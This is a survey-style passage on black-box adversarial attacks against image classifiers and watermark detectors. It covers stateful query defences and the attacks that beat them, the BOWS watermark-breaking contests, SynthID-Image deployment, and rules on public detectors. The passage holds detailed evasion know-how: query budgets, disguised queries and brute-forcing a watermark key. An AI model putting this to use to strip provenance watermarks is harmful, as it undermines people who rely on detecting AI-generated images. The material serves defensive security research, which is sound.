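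On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack made an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms for each targeted adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05. NES, a slower attack that estimates gradients, made 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the defence only forces the attacker to open a new account after each alarm. Both also set off one alarm for every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears them after each alarm. Against an undisguised attack, the defence therefore works much like a limit of 50 queries per account.

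Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried to evade their own defence by disguising each query to look different from earlier ones while usually keeping the same label. Simple edits, such as changing the brightness, left the alarm rate unchanged and often made the attack fail. A disguise learned by a neural network worked better, letting NES succeed in 76% of attempts with an average of 97 alarms, or one for every 138 queries. The same attack would have set off 12 alarms if the defence had compared raw pixels instead of the 256 numbers from its own network.

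An attacker with a single account would have to avoid all 97 alarms. If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, waiting for the history to expire before each alarm would take more than a year. If it instead keeps each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by submitting unrelated images. At the price Google charged in 2019, that would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 without a defence. An attacker with 97 accounts avoids both the wait and the extra queries.

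### Blacklight and the attacks that followed

Comparing each query with every earlier one gets slower as the history grows, which is one reason the 2019 defence clears its history so often. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) gives each query a fingerprint that a computer can look up directly. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most tiny changes. It then converts every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for some datasets) into a number, using a hash function with a secret key that gives identical runs the same number and different runs unrelated ones. The fingerprint is the first 50 of these numbers in numerical order.

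A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs, and changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of them. Two nearly identical images therefore share most of their 50 numbers, while unrelated images share very few. Blacklight flags a query that shares more than 25 numbers with any earlier query from any account.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected most attacks within two to seven queries and the Boundary Attack within 19 to 48. It flagged over 95% of the queries from every attack except the Boundary Attack. The 2019 defence flagged less than 2% on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with one alarm per 51 queries. When Blacklight refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts beat the 2019 defence 78% to 100% of the time.

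Blacklight can clear its history once a day to save space. An attacker who stopped whenever Blacklight refused a query and resumed after the next reset would have needed about three years to attack one CIFAR-10 image with HopSkipJump. The defence was weaker against large perturbations. When Li and colleagues allowed HopSkipJump four times the usual perturbation, Blacklight detected only 40% of the attacks.

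When a defence refuses a query, the attacker learns that the image was too similar to an earlier one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had anticipated a similar problem with banning accounts. They estimated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits of information about the detector from each banned account, and suggested delaying bans to hide which query had been detected. Blacklight refuses flagged queries immediately, so the attacker gets much more direct feedback.

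*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) presented OARS, a method that uses a defence's responses to infer how it measures the similarity between queries, then adapts an existing attack to avoid detection. OARS raised the attacks' success rates against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

Some newer attacks evade Blacklight without being tailored to it. The label-only attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* varies its queries at random. Blacklight detected none of its runs on ImageNet, but detected 95% to 100% of the runs of competing attacks.

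### Three defences that stopped OARS

Later defences changed what they compare. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries in pairs causes false alarms when harmless images look alike, and gives attackers a fixed threshold to stay below. Its defence, QPA, links similar queries into a network and analyses them as a group. GWAD examines how each query differs from the one before, because every attack changes its images in a characteristic way. AdvQDet compares images using a version of CLIP trained to give an image and its attacked copies similar features. When it finds a match, it returns the label it gave the earlier image, so the attacker learns nothing new about the boundary.

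All three defences reportedly reduced OARS's success rate to zero. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues retested them with other attacks in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries from the ordinary Square Attack, which fooled the classifier on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

QPA's developers had tested it mainly with ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ2 version of Square Attack succeeded on only 1% of images in the new tests. At a limit of 0.05, the ℓ∞ version succeeded on 32.5% and a strengthened version on 59.5%. With 14 restarts and a final limit of 0.09, the strengthened version succeeded on 96%. Each restart runs the attack again from a new random start after QPA has cleared its history, which it does every 24 hours, so 14 restarts would take about two weeks. QPA's developers had estimated that an attacker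 would need 333 days.

AdvQDet was the most resistant. It detected OARS within three queries, and OARS never succeeded against it. Ali and colleagues therefore developed DazzlePatch, an attack that disguises its queries so that they look like different pictures. The next table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack had succeeded so far, with successes from earlier runs included:

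| Restarts so far | ℓ∞ limit | Square Attack, strengthened | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping as an added defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 21 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

DazzlePatch reached the 75.5% success rate with 22 runs and a limit of 0.09, which lets pixel values change by up to 23 out of 255. At the limit of 0.05 used in AdvQDet's original tests, the success rate was 39%.

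Part of the 75.5% is due more to a weak classifier than to a weak detector. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of Square Attack's queries, which leaves about two unflagged queries in a run of 700, yet Square Attack still succeeded on almost half the images after 21 restarts. For many images, a few dozen nearly random perturbations of this size were probably enough. A stateful defence cannot stop an attack that succeeds before there are earlier queries to compare. The disguise accounts for the remaining 26.5 percentage points of the 75.5%.

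### False alarms and storage

Fingerprints take up little storage. The 2019 defence needs 5.5 GB for 10.8 million queries, and Blacklight needs about 2 GB per million. AdvQDet's developers put its storage at 95 GB for a million users with 100 queries each. Searching can be a greater burden than storage. Li and colleagues found that comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes, while Blacklight searches 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

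False alarms are harder to assess because the tests often use unrelated images. At its normal threshold of 25 shared numbers, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images, and at a threshold of 15 it flagged 0.74%. On a social network as busy as X, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 260,000 false alarms a day. But real users submit similar images for innocent reasons. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which both the 2019 defence and Blacklight might flag. People also repost popular pictures, so a detector of AI-generated images on a social network would probably receive many near-copies.

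Ali and colleagues measured how often AdvQDet wrongly matched German traffic signs of different classes. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, it matched 91% of 30 km/h signs and 16% of stop signs to a sign of another class. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced these rates to 32% and 0.5%, but the rate for 80 km/h signs was still 73%. These errors matter more for AdvQDet than for a defence that refuses queries, because AdvQDet returns the label of the earlier image it matched and can therefore give an honest user the wrong answer.

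### Queries that cost more than others

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for security systems. If a social network filters out nude images, uploading a picture that the filter accepts costs an attacker almost nothing, but uploading one that it flags can lead to a suspended account. They write the attacker's cost as

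c₀ × (all queries) + c_f × (flagged queries),

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_f is the additional cost of a flagged one. "Flagged" here means that the classifier put the image in the forbidden class, regardless of whether it resembles earlier queries.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. Between 50% and 84% of each attack's queries to a ResNet-50 got the image's original label, which was treated as the forbidden class. An attacker can reduce this share when measuring the distance to the boundary. If the boundary has 10,000 possible positions, a binary search takes about 14 queries, and about half of them land on the flagged side. An attacker who moves towards the boundary from the accepted side, one position at a time, may need 10,000 queries but crosses the boundary only once.

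Debenedetti and colleagues adapted several attacks in this way and recorded how many queries they needed to reach a given median perturbation. Some figures for the adapted attacks on ResNet-50 are approximate because they come from published ratios.

| Target and perturbation | Attack | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial nudity filter, ℓ∞ 32/255 | RayS | 172 | 225 |
| | RayS, adapted | 79 | 311 |
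| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | RayS | 244 | 328 |
| | RayS, adapted | 103 | about 390 |
| | RayS, adapted with a coarse and a fine search | about 138 | about 215 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 10 | HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 |
| | HopSkipJump, adapted | about 610 | about 1.1 million |

On the commercial filter, the adapted RayS made 86 more queries overall but 93 fewer flagged ones, so its total cost is lower whenever c_f is at least as large as c₀. The perturbation was noticeable, partly because the filter accepts only whole pixel levels. HopSkipJump benefits much less from being adapted because most of its queries probe around the boundary, and about half of those are flagged whatever the attacker does. Its adapted version makes about 3,300 extra queries for each flagged query it avoids.

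Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a flagged upload. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged upload costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one. If a service restricts an account after seven violations, the attack on the commercial filter would need about 25 accounts with the original RayS and 12 with the adapted version.

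The same reasoning applies to detectors of AI-generated images only if the service penalises users for one of the detector's answers. A platform that bans users for posting AI-generated images would make removal attacks harder, but one that only labels the images would not. A stateful defence may also detect the adapted attacks more easily, since they usually submit more near-identical images. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include such defences in their measure of attack difficulty.

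### Changing the answers

A service can withhold its confidence scores and return only labels. Li and colleagues ran versions of NES with and without scores on unprotected networks. On CIFAR-10, the median attack took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels alone. On ImageNet, the median attack with scores took 10,213 queries, while fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000.

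These figures exaggerate the protection, because NES is a poor label-only attack. HopSkipJump took a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet, although with an ℓ2 limit rather than an ℓ∞ limit. Hiding the scores does not reduce accuracy, but honest users can no longer see how certain an answer is. Hiding them might also help the newer stateful defences, since Ali and colleagues gave their attacks access to scores and left label-only versions for later work.

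Randomising the answers lowers accuracy, as the tests of noise against PopSkipJump showed. Zimmer and colleagues reduced this loss by adding noise only when the classifier's confidence was low. Most genuine images get a high confidence, but an attack that searches near the decision boundary keeps submitting low-confidence images, because two labels tie at the boundary and neither can have a probability above one half. On CIFAR-10, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image gave an accuracy of 82%, and 71% of images withstood PopSkipJump. Adding it only below a confidence of 0.8 gave an accuracy of 94%, and 59% of images withstood the attack. The restricted noise kept about half the gain in robustness and lowered accuracy by one percentage point compared with using no noise.

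The same approach worked with JPEG compression, which is not random. On ImageNet, compressing only images classified with confidence below 0.3 raised the share of images that withstood the SurFree attack from 61% to 82% and lowered accuracy from 81% to 80%. Each of these robustness figures comes from 100 images, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Neighbouring settings also sometimes gave very different results.

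Random cropping helped AdvQDet against DazzlePatch, as the table above shows, but was less useful alone. When Zimmer and colleagues cropped 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to 27 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy fell to 88% and only 34% of images withstood PopSkipJump, fewer than with no defence. Cropping may help AdvQDet mainly by interfering with DazzlePatch's disguise.

A service could refuse to give uncertain answers instead of randomising them. For a 32-bit watermark that needs 27 matching bits, a detector might give no verdict at 24 to 26 matches. If the bits of unmarked images behave like coin flips, the detector would give no verdict on about 0.34% of those images. An attacker who wanted the verdict "no watermark" would have to change nine bits instead of six. But a refusal is a third answer with its own boundary, and an attacker who receives one learns that the image is close to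 the threshold.

A service can also monitor uncertain queries without refusing them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a defence that flags accounts that submit many images whose top two labels have nearly equal probabilities. It does not rely on the images resembling one another, so harmless near-copies should cause fewer false alarms. However, an attacker who can submit images near the decision boundary may already be close to success.

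### Attacks that need few or no queries on an image

Limits per image and searches for near-copies both assume that the attacker keeps returning to the same picture. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, avoided this by learning one perturbation from many different images, with only one or two queries on each. They then added it to images that the attack had never queried. After learning from 40,000 ImageNet pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the perturbation fooled these shares of the new ones:

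| Network | One query per image | Two queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 71% |
| ResNet-101 | 61% | 65% |
| VGG-16 | 67% | 77% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72% | 64% |
| Inception v3 | 22% | 46% |

A limit on total queries would still make this attack harder, since it takes 40,000 to 80,000 of them. The attack also needs the classifier's scores. But the attacker has to make these queries only once and can then use the perturbation on any number of images. Forcing a chosen label was much harder, taking about 4 million queries to succeed on 44% to 52% of images, which Willmott and colleagues consider impractical.

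Transfer attacks make no queries to the target, so a stateful defence cannot detect them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations on a substitute model trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the target. Within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, these fooled the target on 59% to 74% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 19% when the attacker chose the label. Training the target on adversarial examples from several other networks reduced these rates to 14–16% and 1%. It also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%, close to the remaining success rates of the untargeted attacks.

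*A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that blocking queries does not protect watermarks when the attacker combines many substitute watermark models. Earlier results had suggested that blocking queries might be enough, because the 2023 attack by Jiang, Zhang and Gong, which used one substitute, failed once the detection threshold was low enough. With 100 substitutes, the 2024 attack removed HiDDeN watermarks from more than 85% of images, whatever the target's architecture or watermark length. The single-substitute attack had an evasion rate at or near zero in the same tests. The 2024 attack also succeeded on more than 77% of images with StegaStamp, Stable Signature and the smoothed versions of HiDDeN and StegaStamp.

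These perturbations are larger than those found with queries. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.09 for the easiest HiDDeN target and up to 0.25 for others, whereas the query attack on HiDDeN needed only 0.032 after 30 queries. The tests used different images and differently trained watermarks, but they suggest that blocking queries would force an attacker to make changes about three to eight times as large. The altered images still had an average structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Hu and colleagues do not know whether the attack would work on a watermark that differs completely from all the substitutes.

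## Deployed detectors and who may query them

In most of the experiments above, researchers attacked models on their own machines, where a query takes only computing time. A company that offers a detector as a service decides who may query it, how often, and how much each answer reveals. Published attacks on such services are few and mostly old. The best records come from two public contests in which outsiders attacked a real watermark detector under a daily query limit.

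### Tests on commercial image services

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models sold by Clarifai. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The models returned names with confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. The attack succeeded if the model gave a different name or none.

On a few pictures, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared perturbation was about 10⁻⁷, as small as on ordinary ImageNet networks. On most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of 8 to 25 levels out of 255. Brendel and colleagues concluded that Clarifai's models were harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. But they give no query counts for Clarifai, and the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge on a local ResNet-50. A shorter search on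 Clarifai would also have left larger perturbations, so the comparison is weak evidence of where Clarifai's decision boundaries lay.

Liu and colleagues give query counts for their 2019 test of qFool on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of tags for each image. The attack used only the top tag. After 1,500 queries and a typical change of about 2.2 levels, the top tag for one picture went from "dog like mammal" to "hair". After 500 queries and a typical change of about 0.4 levels, the top tag for a picture of a flag became "sky".

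These are two selected examples, and the test for success was lenient. A dog has hair, and there is often sky behind a flag, so the attack may only have swapped the order of two reasonable tags. An attack on a detector with two possible answers succeeds only if the detector gives the wrong one. The attack by Debenedetti and colleagues on a commercial nudity filter is the more relevant result from a live service. It needed a few hundred queries and left a noticeable perturbation.

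There is even less published evidence on commercial detectors of AI-generated images. Guo and colleagues tested two, Hive and Illuminarty, through their web pages. They had to upload each image by hand and could make only 100 queries a day, so they used 200 images, half of them generated, and submitted each one with and without strong Gaussian noise. Hive made no errors without the noise but missed 23% of the generated images with it. Illuminarty's miss rate rose from 20% to 86% when the noise was added.

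The noise did not depend on any earlier answer, so this was not a query attack. An attacker willing to accept a visibly noisy picture could have fooled Hive about a quarter of the time without querying it, and no cap on queries would have prevented that. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 51 levels, and query attacks are meant to get the same result with a much smaller change.

### The first watermark-breaking contest

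A European research network on cryptology organised the Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest, which ran from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006. According to *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest* (Piva and Barni, 2007), the contest's aim was to find out how and when a watermark can be broken while keeping the image quality as high as possible.

Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, describes the rules. Entrants received three watermarked greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels and had to make the watermark unreadable in all of them. They could upload altered images to a server, which reported whether the watermark was still there and how good the image quality was. The measure of quality was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

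PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/e),

where e is the typical change to a pixel, in levels. A higher PSNR therefore means a smaller perturbation. The contest required more than 30 dB, or a typical change of less than about 8 levels, and the entrant with the highest average over the three images won.

At first, each internet address could make 40 queries a day. Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) explain in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* that this limit was meant to prevent attacks based on many queries. The organisers raised it to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March. They kept the watermarking method secret for the first three months and then published it.

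The winners of the secret phase needed few queries to work out the method. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe submitting images that they had damaged beyond recognition in particular ways. If the detector still found the watermark, the damage had missed the part of the image that carried it. One such image, with a PSNR of 4 dB, suggested that the watermark was in the DCT patterns of 8 × 8 blocks. They then narrowed it down to 12 of the 64 patterns in each block by deleting groups of them.

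They report that a person investigating a detector this way needs dozens of queries, while an automatic method needs hundreds or thousands. They then found that enlarging a few of the right coefficients defeated the detector. On one image, four out of 49,152 were enough. The altered images had an average PSNR of 39.2 dB, a typical change of 2.8 levels, but the changes were concentrated in a few blocks and easy to see.

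Westfeld won the second phase with a sensitivity attack after a failed first attempt. Westfeld raised and lowered 4,096 coefficients one at a time and found 308 for which either change removed the watermark, which cannot happen on a flat boundary. The watermark's decoding method probably made the boundary irregular.

The second attempt started from three coefficients that together removed the watermark from a picture of a strawberry. Westfeld then tested other coefficients one by one. Each test spread the change over the three original coefficients and the new one, at a strength that would improve on the best PSNR so far. If the watermark was still gone, the new coefficient was useful. About 2,500 queries found 30 useful coefficients, and changing these together gave a PSNR of 49.0 dB. After about 100,000 queries per image, the three results were between 57 and 61 dB. No pixel had changed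 by more than 4 levels, and about 95% had not changed at all.

Random noise strong enough to remove the watermark from the strawberry picture left it with a PSNR of about 20 dB. That noise was more than a hundred times as large as the perturbation Westfeld found. The flat-boundary theory predicts a gap of that order for a watermark spread over 49,152 coefficients.

### What the contest's limits did

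The next table shows the query counts as waiting times for someone with one internet address. The first row describes an attack by Earl, another entrant, which Comesaña and Pérez-González summarise.

| Attack | Queries per image | PSNR | Typical change | Time at 40 a day | Time at 3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | about 1,500 | 35–38 dB | 3.2–4.5 levels | 38 days | half a day |
| Westfeld, strawberry | about 2,500 | 49.0 dB | 0.9 levels | 63 days | under a day |
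| Westfeld, all three images | about 100,000 | 57–61 dB | 0.2–0.4 levels | nearly 7 years | 33 days |

If the organisers had kept the first limit for all six months, one address could have made about 7,300 queries, or 2,400 per image. That would have ruled out Westfeld's final result, at 61 dB, but not the one at 49 dB. The difference matters more than the typical change suggests, because the changes at 49 dB could be visible as small patches. At that level, the attack changed at most 30 of the 4,096 blocks, each by about 10 levels. At 61 dB, it changed about 420 coefficients, which altered each block by less than one level.

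Because the method became public halfway through, it is impossible to tell from the winning scores alone whether secrecy or the number of queries mattered more. Westfeld began the sensitivity attack nine days after publication, but thought the same quality would have been possible without knowing the method. Comesaña and Pérez-González's Blind Newton attack is better evidence, because it used no knowledge of the watermark and reached 56 to 58 dB, close to Westfeld's result. But it had unlimited queries. A full iteration measures 262,144 pixel directions, and even with ten queries per direction, one address would have needed more than two years at 3,000 queries a day.

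A query limit protects a detector only as long as nobody can build a copy of it. The attackers got round the limit by guessing the watermark's secret key. A version of the watermark's code was public, so they tried one key after another until all three images decoded to the same message. After nine days of computing, they found the key, 7168, and the message, "BOWS*". They could then run the detector on their own computers as often as they liked, and could also have forged the watermark.

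The results from the Blind Newton attack were also fragile. A reviewer copied the three attacked pictures out of the paper's PDF, and the detector found the watermark again in two of them. Comesaña and Pérez-González think the copying smoothed the images, which weakened the perturbation more than the watermark. An image just across the decision boundary may therefore evade the detector at first but be detected after someone resizes or reposts it. To avoid this, an attacker has to move the image further past the boundary, which requires a larger perturbation.

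The second contest ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*. *Broken Arrows* (2008) describes the contest's watermark, which included security precautions such as a more varied watermark signal. Each address was limited to 30 queries a day, so 100,000 queries from one address would have taken about nine years. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) reports that the organisers lifted this limit for the second of the contest's three episodes to allow sensitivity attacks.

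### What a daily cap means in time

Under a cap of 100 queries a day, like the one Guo and colleagues met, the number of queries an attack needs determines how many days it takes. With one capped account, HopSkipJump would take 10 days (1,000 queries) to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 9.75 on ImageNet and 200 days (20,000 queries) to reach 0.84.

If an attacker has a accounts, each with a cap of c queries a day, and wants to alter N images at q queries each, the attack takes

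N × q / (a × c) days.

The next table applies this to a cap of 100 queries. The query counts come from the 30-query attack on HiDDeN, the FBA2D tests on passive detectors, and the largest budget Guo and colleagues tested.

| Queries per image | One image, one account | One image, 20 accounts | 1,000 images, 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | a morning | a morning | 15 days |
| 500 | 5 days | a morning | 250 days |
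| 10,000 | 100 days | 5 days | nearly 14 years |

The cap is a serious obstacle to someone who wants to strip the watermark from thousands of pictures, but a minor one to someone with a single important picture and a few weeks to prepare it. It helps most when the attacker needs the picture quickly. A fake photograph of this morning's event is of little use in 100 days, but one made for an election can be prepared in advance.

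An attacker who learns a reusable perturbation doesn't have to repeat the queries for each image. At this cap, 20 accounts could make the 40,000 queries needed for Willmott and colleagues' reusable perturbation in 20 days, but only against a detector that returns scores.

A cap on queries to a company's verification page also doesn't limit queries made elsewhere. If a social network checks every upload and labels the images it identifies as AI-generated, an attacker could query the detector by posting pictures and reading the labels, within whatever limits the network sets. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to check most of the content shared on the web, far more often than encoders add watermarks. Hive and Illuminarty charge for access through a programming interface instead of capping queries, though Guo and colleagues got no reply when they asked Hive about access.

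### SynthID-Image

The October 2025 paper on SynthID-Image by Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the fullest public account of a deployed watermark. By then, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames with the system. One neural network adds the watermark to each finished picture, and another detects it. The system can also carry a hidden message, for example to tell Google's partners apart, but the detector first decides only whether the watermark is there.

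Gowal and colleagues consider three ways of deploying such a system:

| Setting | Who has access | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Internal service | The owner runs the encoder and usually the decoder, and may let partners or the public submit images for checking | Smallest attack surface, since the owner controls queries and keys |
| Service for other companies | Customers can use both encoder and decoder | Customers can get the same picture with and without its watermark, which makes several attacks easier |
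| Open models | Anyone can download the encoder, the decoder or both | Removal becomes particularly easy, so the main concern moves to forgery |

An attacker can also use an open model as the substitute in a transfer attack on a closed model from the same family.

Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. For the closed system, they aim to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale", which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has full access. The qualifier "at scale" is important because an attack that takes 10,000 queries per image would need ten billion queries to strip a million images, but only 10,000 to strip one.

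Gowal and colleagues mention limiting queries per second but give no figure. Even a limit of one query per second would allow a 10,000-query attack in under three hours. They also mention giving some trusted customers the encoder but not the decoder, which leaves those customers with nothing to query.

The other measures change what an attacker can learn from a query. The watermark depends on the content of the picture, so a pattern taken from one image should not work on another. This is meant to prevent the attack that defeats a linear detector, in which an attacker learns the boundary once and can then use it on every image. Google can also update the decoder at any time, and an image that passed the old version may fail the new one. Updating the encoder would not help pictures already in circulation, which keep their existing watermark and any weakness in it.

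The answer that users receive need not include a score either. Gowal and colleagues compare an image's detection score with the scores of stored calibration images. Suppose n of these have no watermark and k of them score at least as high as the new image. The p-value for "not watermarked" is then

(1 + k)/(n + 1).

If nine of 9,999 unmarked images score as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.001, and the service can reject the hypothesis that the new image is not watermarked at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It computes a second p-value in the same way from watermarked images. If the two p-values are inconclusive, the service can decline to answer.

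To guard against forgery, Google could also keep a compact description of every picture it generates and require a picture to match one of these descriptions as well as carry a valid watermark. A forger who added the watermark to a real photograph would still fail, because Google never generated that photograph. The descriptions take up storage, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so Gowal and colleagues expect an owner to delete descriptions after a time.

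None of this shows how many queries an attack on SynthID-Image would need, because the paper contains no query curve. Its main robustness test covers 30 ordinary edits, such as cropping, compression and filters. The version offered to partners detected 99.98% of watermarked images after edits of random strength, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is much better than the competing watermarks did in the same test. But, as with StegaStamp, resistance to ordinary edits is weak evidence of how close the decision boundary is.

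### Who can use the detectors

When the paper appeared, only a small group of trusted testers could use Google's verification service. A month later, in November 2025, Google added image verification to its Gemini app, where any user can upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made it. The decoder stayed on Google's servers.

Gowal and colleagues report that by October 2025, Meta and Microsoft had released watermarking models that anyone could download, but Meta had no public verification service. They also report that OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for its images but had not released one. A query limit cannot protect a downloadable detector, because an attacker can run it on their own computer and compute its gradients.

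Signed metadata avoids the problem in another way. Under the C2PA standard, a file carries a cryptographically signed record of its origin. Anyone can check the signature without learning how to forge one, so unlimited public checking is harmless. But the record is easy to delete, and many programs delete it by accident, so companies also add watermarks. Gowal and colleagues hope that watermarks with longer messages could one day carry signatures too, so that the public could check them safely.

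### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. Users must be able to upload a file or give a web address, and to call the tool from their own software. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026.

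The Act allows reasonable limits on access when there is a demonstrable risk to the security or integrity of the provider's AI system, but it sets no specific query limit. A daily cap seems easy to defend on this basis, while restricting the tool to approved testers seems much harder to defend. The Act also requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in their output that is extremely difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A provider must therefore make a mark that resists attackers while giving them a detector that their programs can call.

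The Act's privacy rules make it harder to defend against query attacks. Providers may not collect personal information from people who use the tool, apart from contact details that users volunteer with feedback, and may not keep submitted content longer than they need to comply. But a cap on queries per person requires recognising that person, and a stateful defence requires a record of earlier queries. It is unclear whether storing a scrambled fingerprint of an image counts as keeping its content.

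Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable form and to make them detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The article does not mention a public tool or a limit on queries. Under the first draft of the accompanying code of practice, from December 2025, companies that signed the voluntary code would offer a free interface or public detector that reports a confidence score.

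Reporting a confidence score with each result would help honest users tell a clear result from a doubtful one, but it would also let attackers use score-based attacks instead of decision-based ones. A provider could reduce this harm by reporting only a few broad levels of confidence, since small changes to an image would then seldom change the reported level.

### The argument over access

People who favour open detectors argue that a watermark only its owner can read is of no use to a reader, a local newspaper or a court, because they have to take the owner's word about every picture. Gowal and colleagues partly agree, writing that SynthID can help against misinformation only as part of a wider set of tools that show the public where content came from.

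There is also a scientific case for open access. Comesaña and Pérez-González argue that public challenges expose the weaknesses of current methods, test attacks developed under theoretical conditions, and bring in many independent attackers who try things the designers did not think of. Closed access limited what Guo and colleagues could test. They could use thousands of images and 10,000 queries per image on StegaStamp, but only 200 images and one kind of noise on Hive. A query cap slows independent testers as much as attackers, so the public knows less about how secure the detector is.

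Those who favour restricted access reply that the harm from opening a detector is hard to undo. Every answer gives an attacker some information, and a weakness in the encoder remains in billions of pictures even after it is discovered. A company that controls access can give journalists and researchers generous query limits because it knows who they are, and can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

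Restricting queries to a watermark detector does little against someone who wants an unmarked fake, because, as Guo and colleagues point out, that person can generate the picture with a public model that adds no watermark. It does more to protect people who rely on a positive result, because someone who wants to discredit a real photograph has to forge a particular company's watermark, which no other generator will add.
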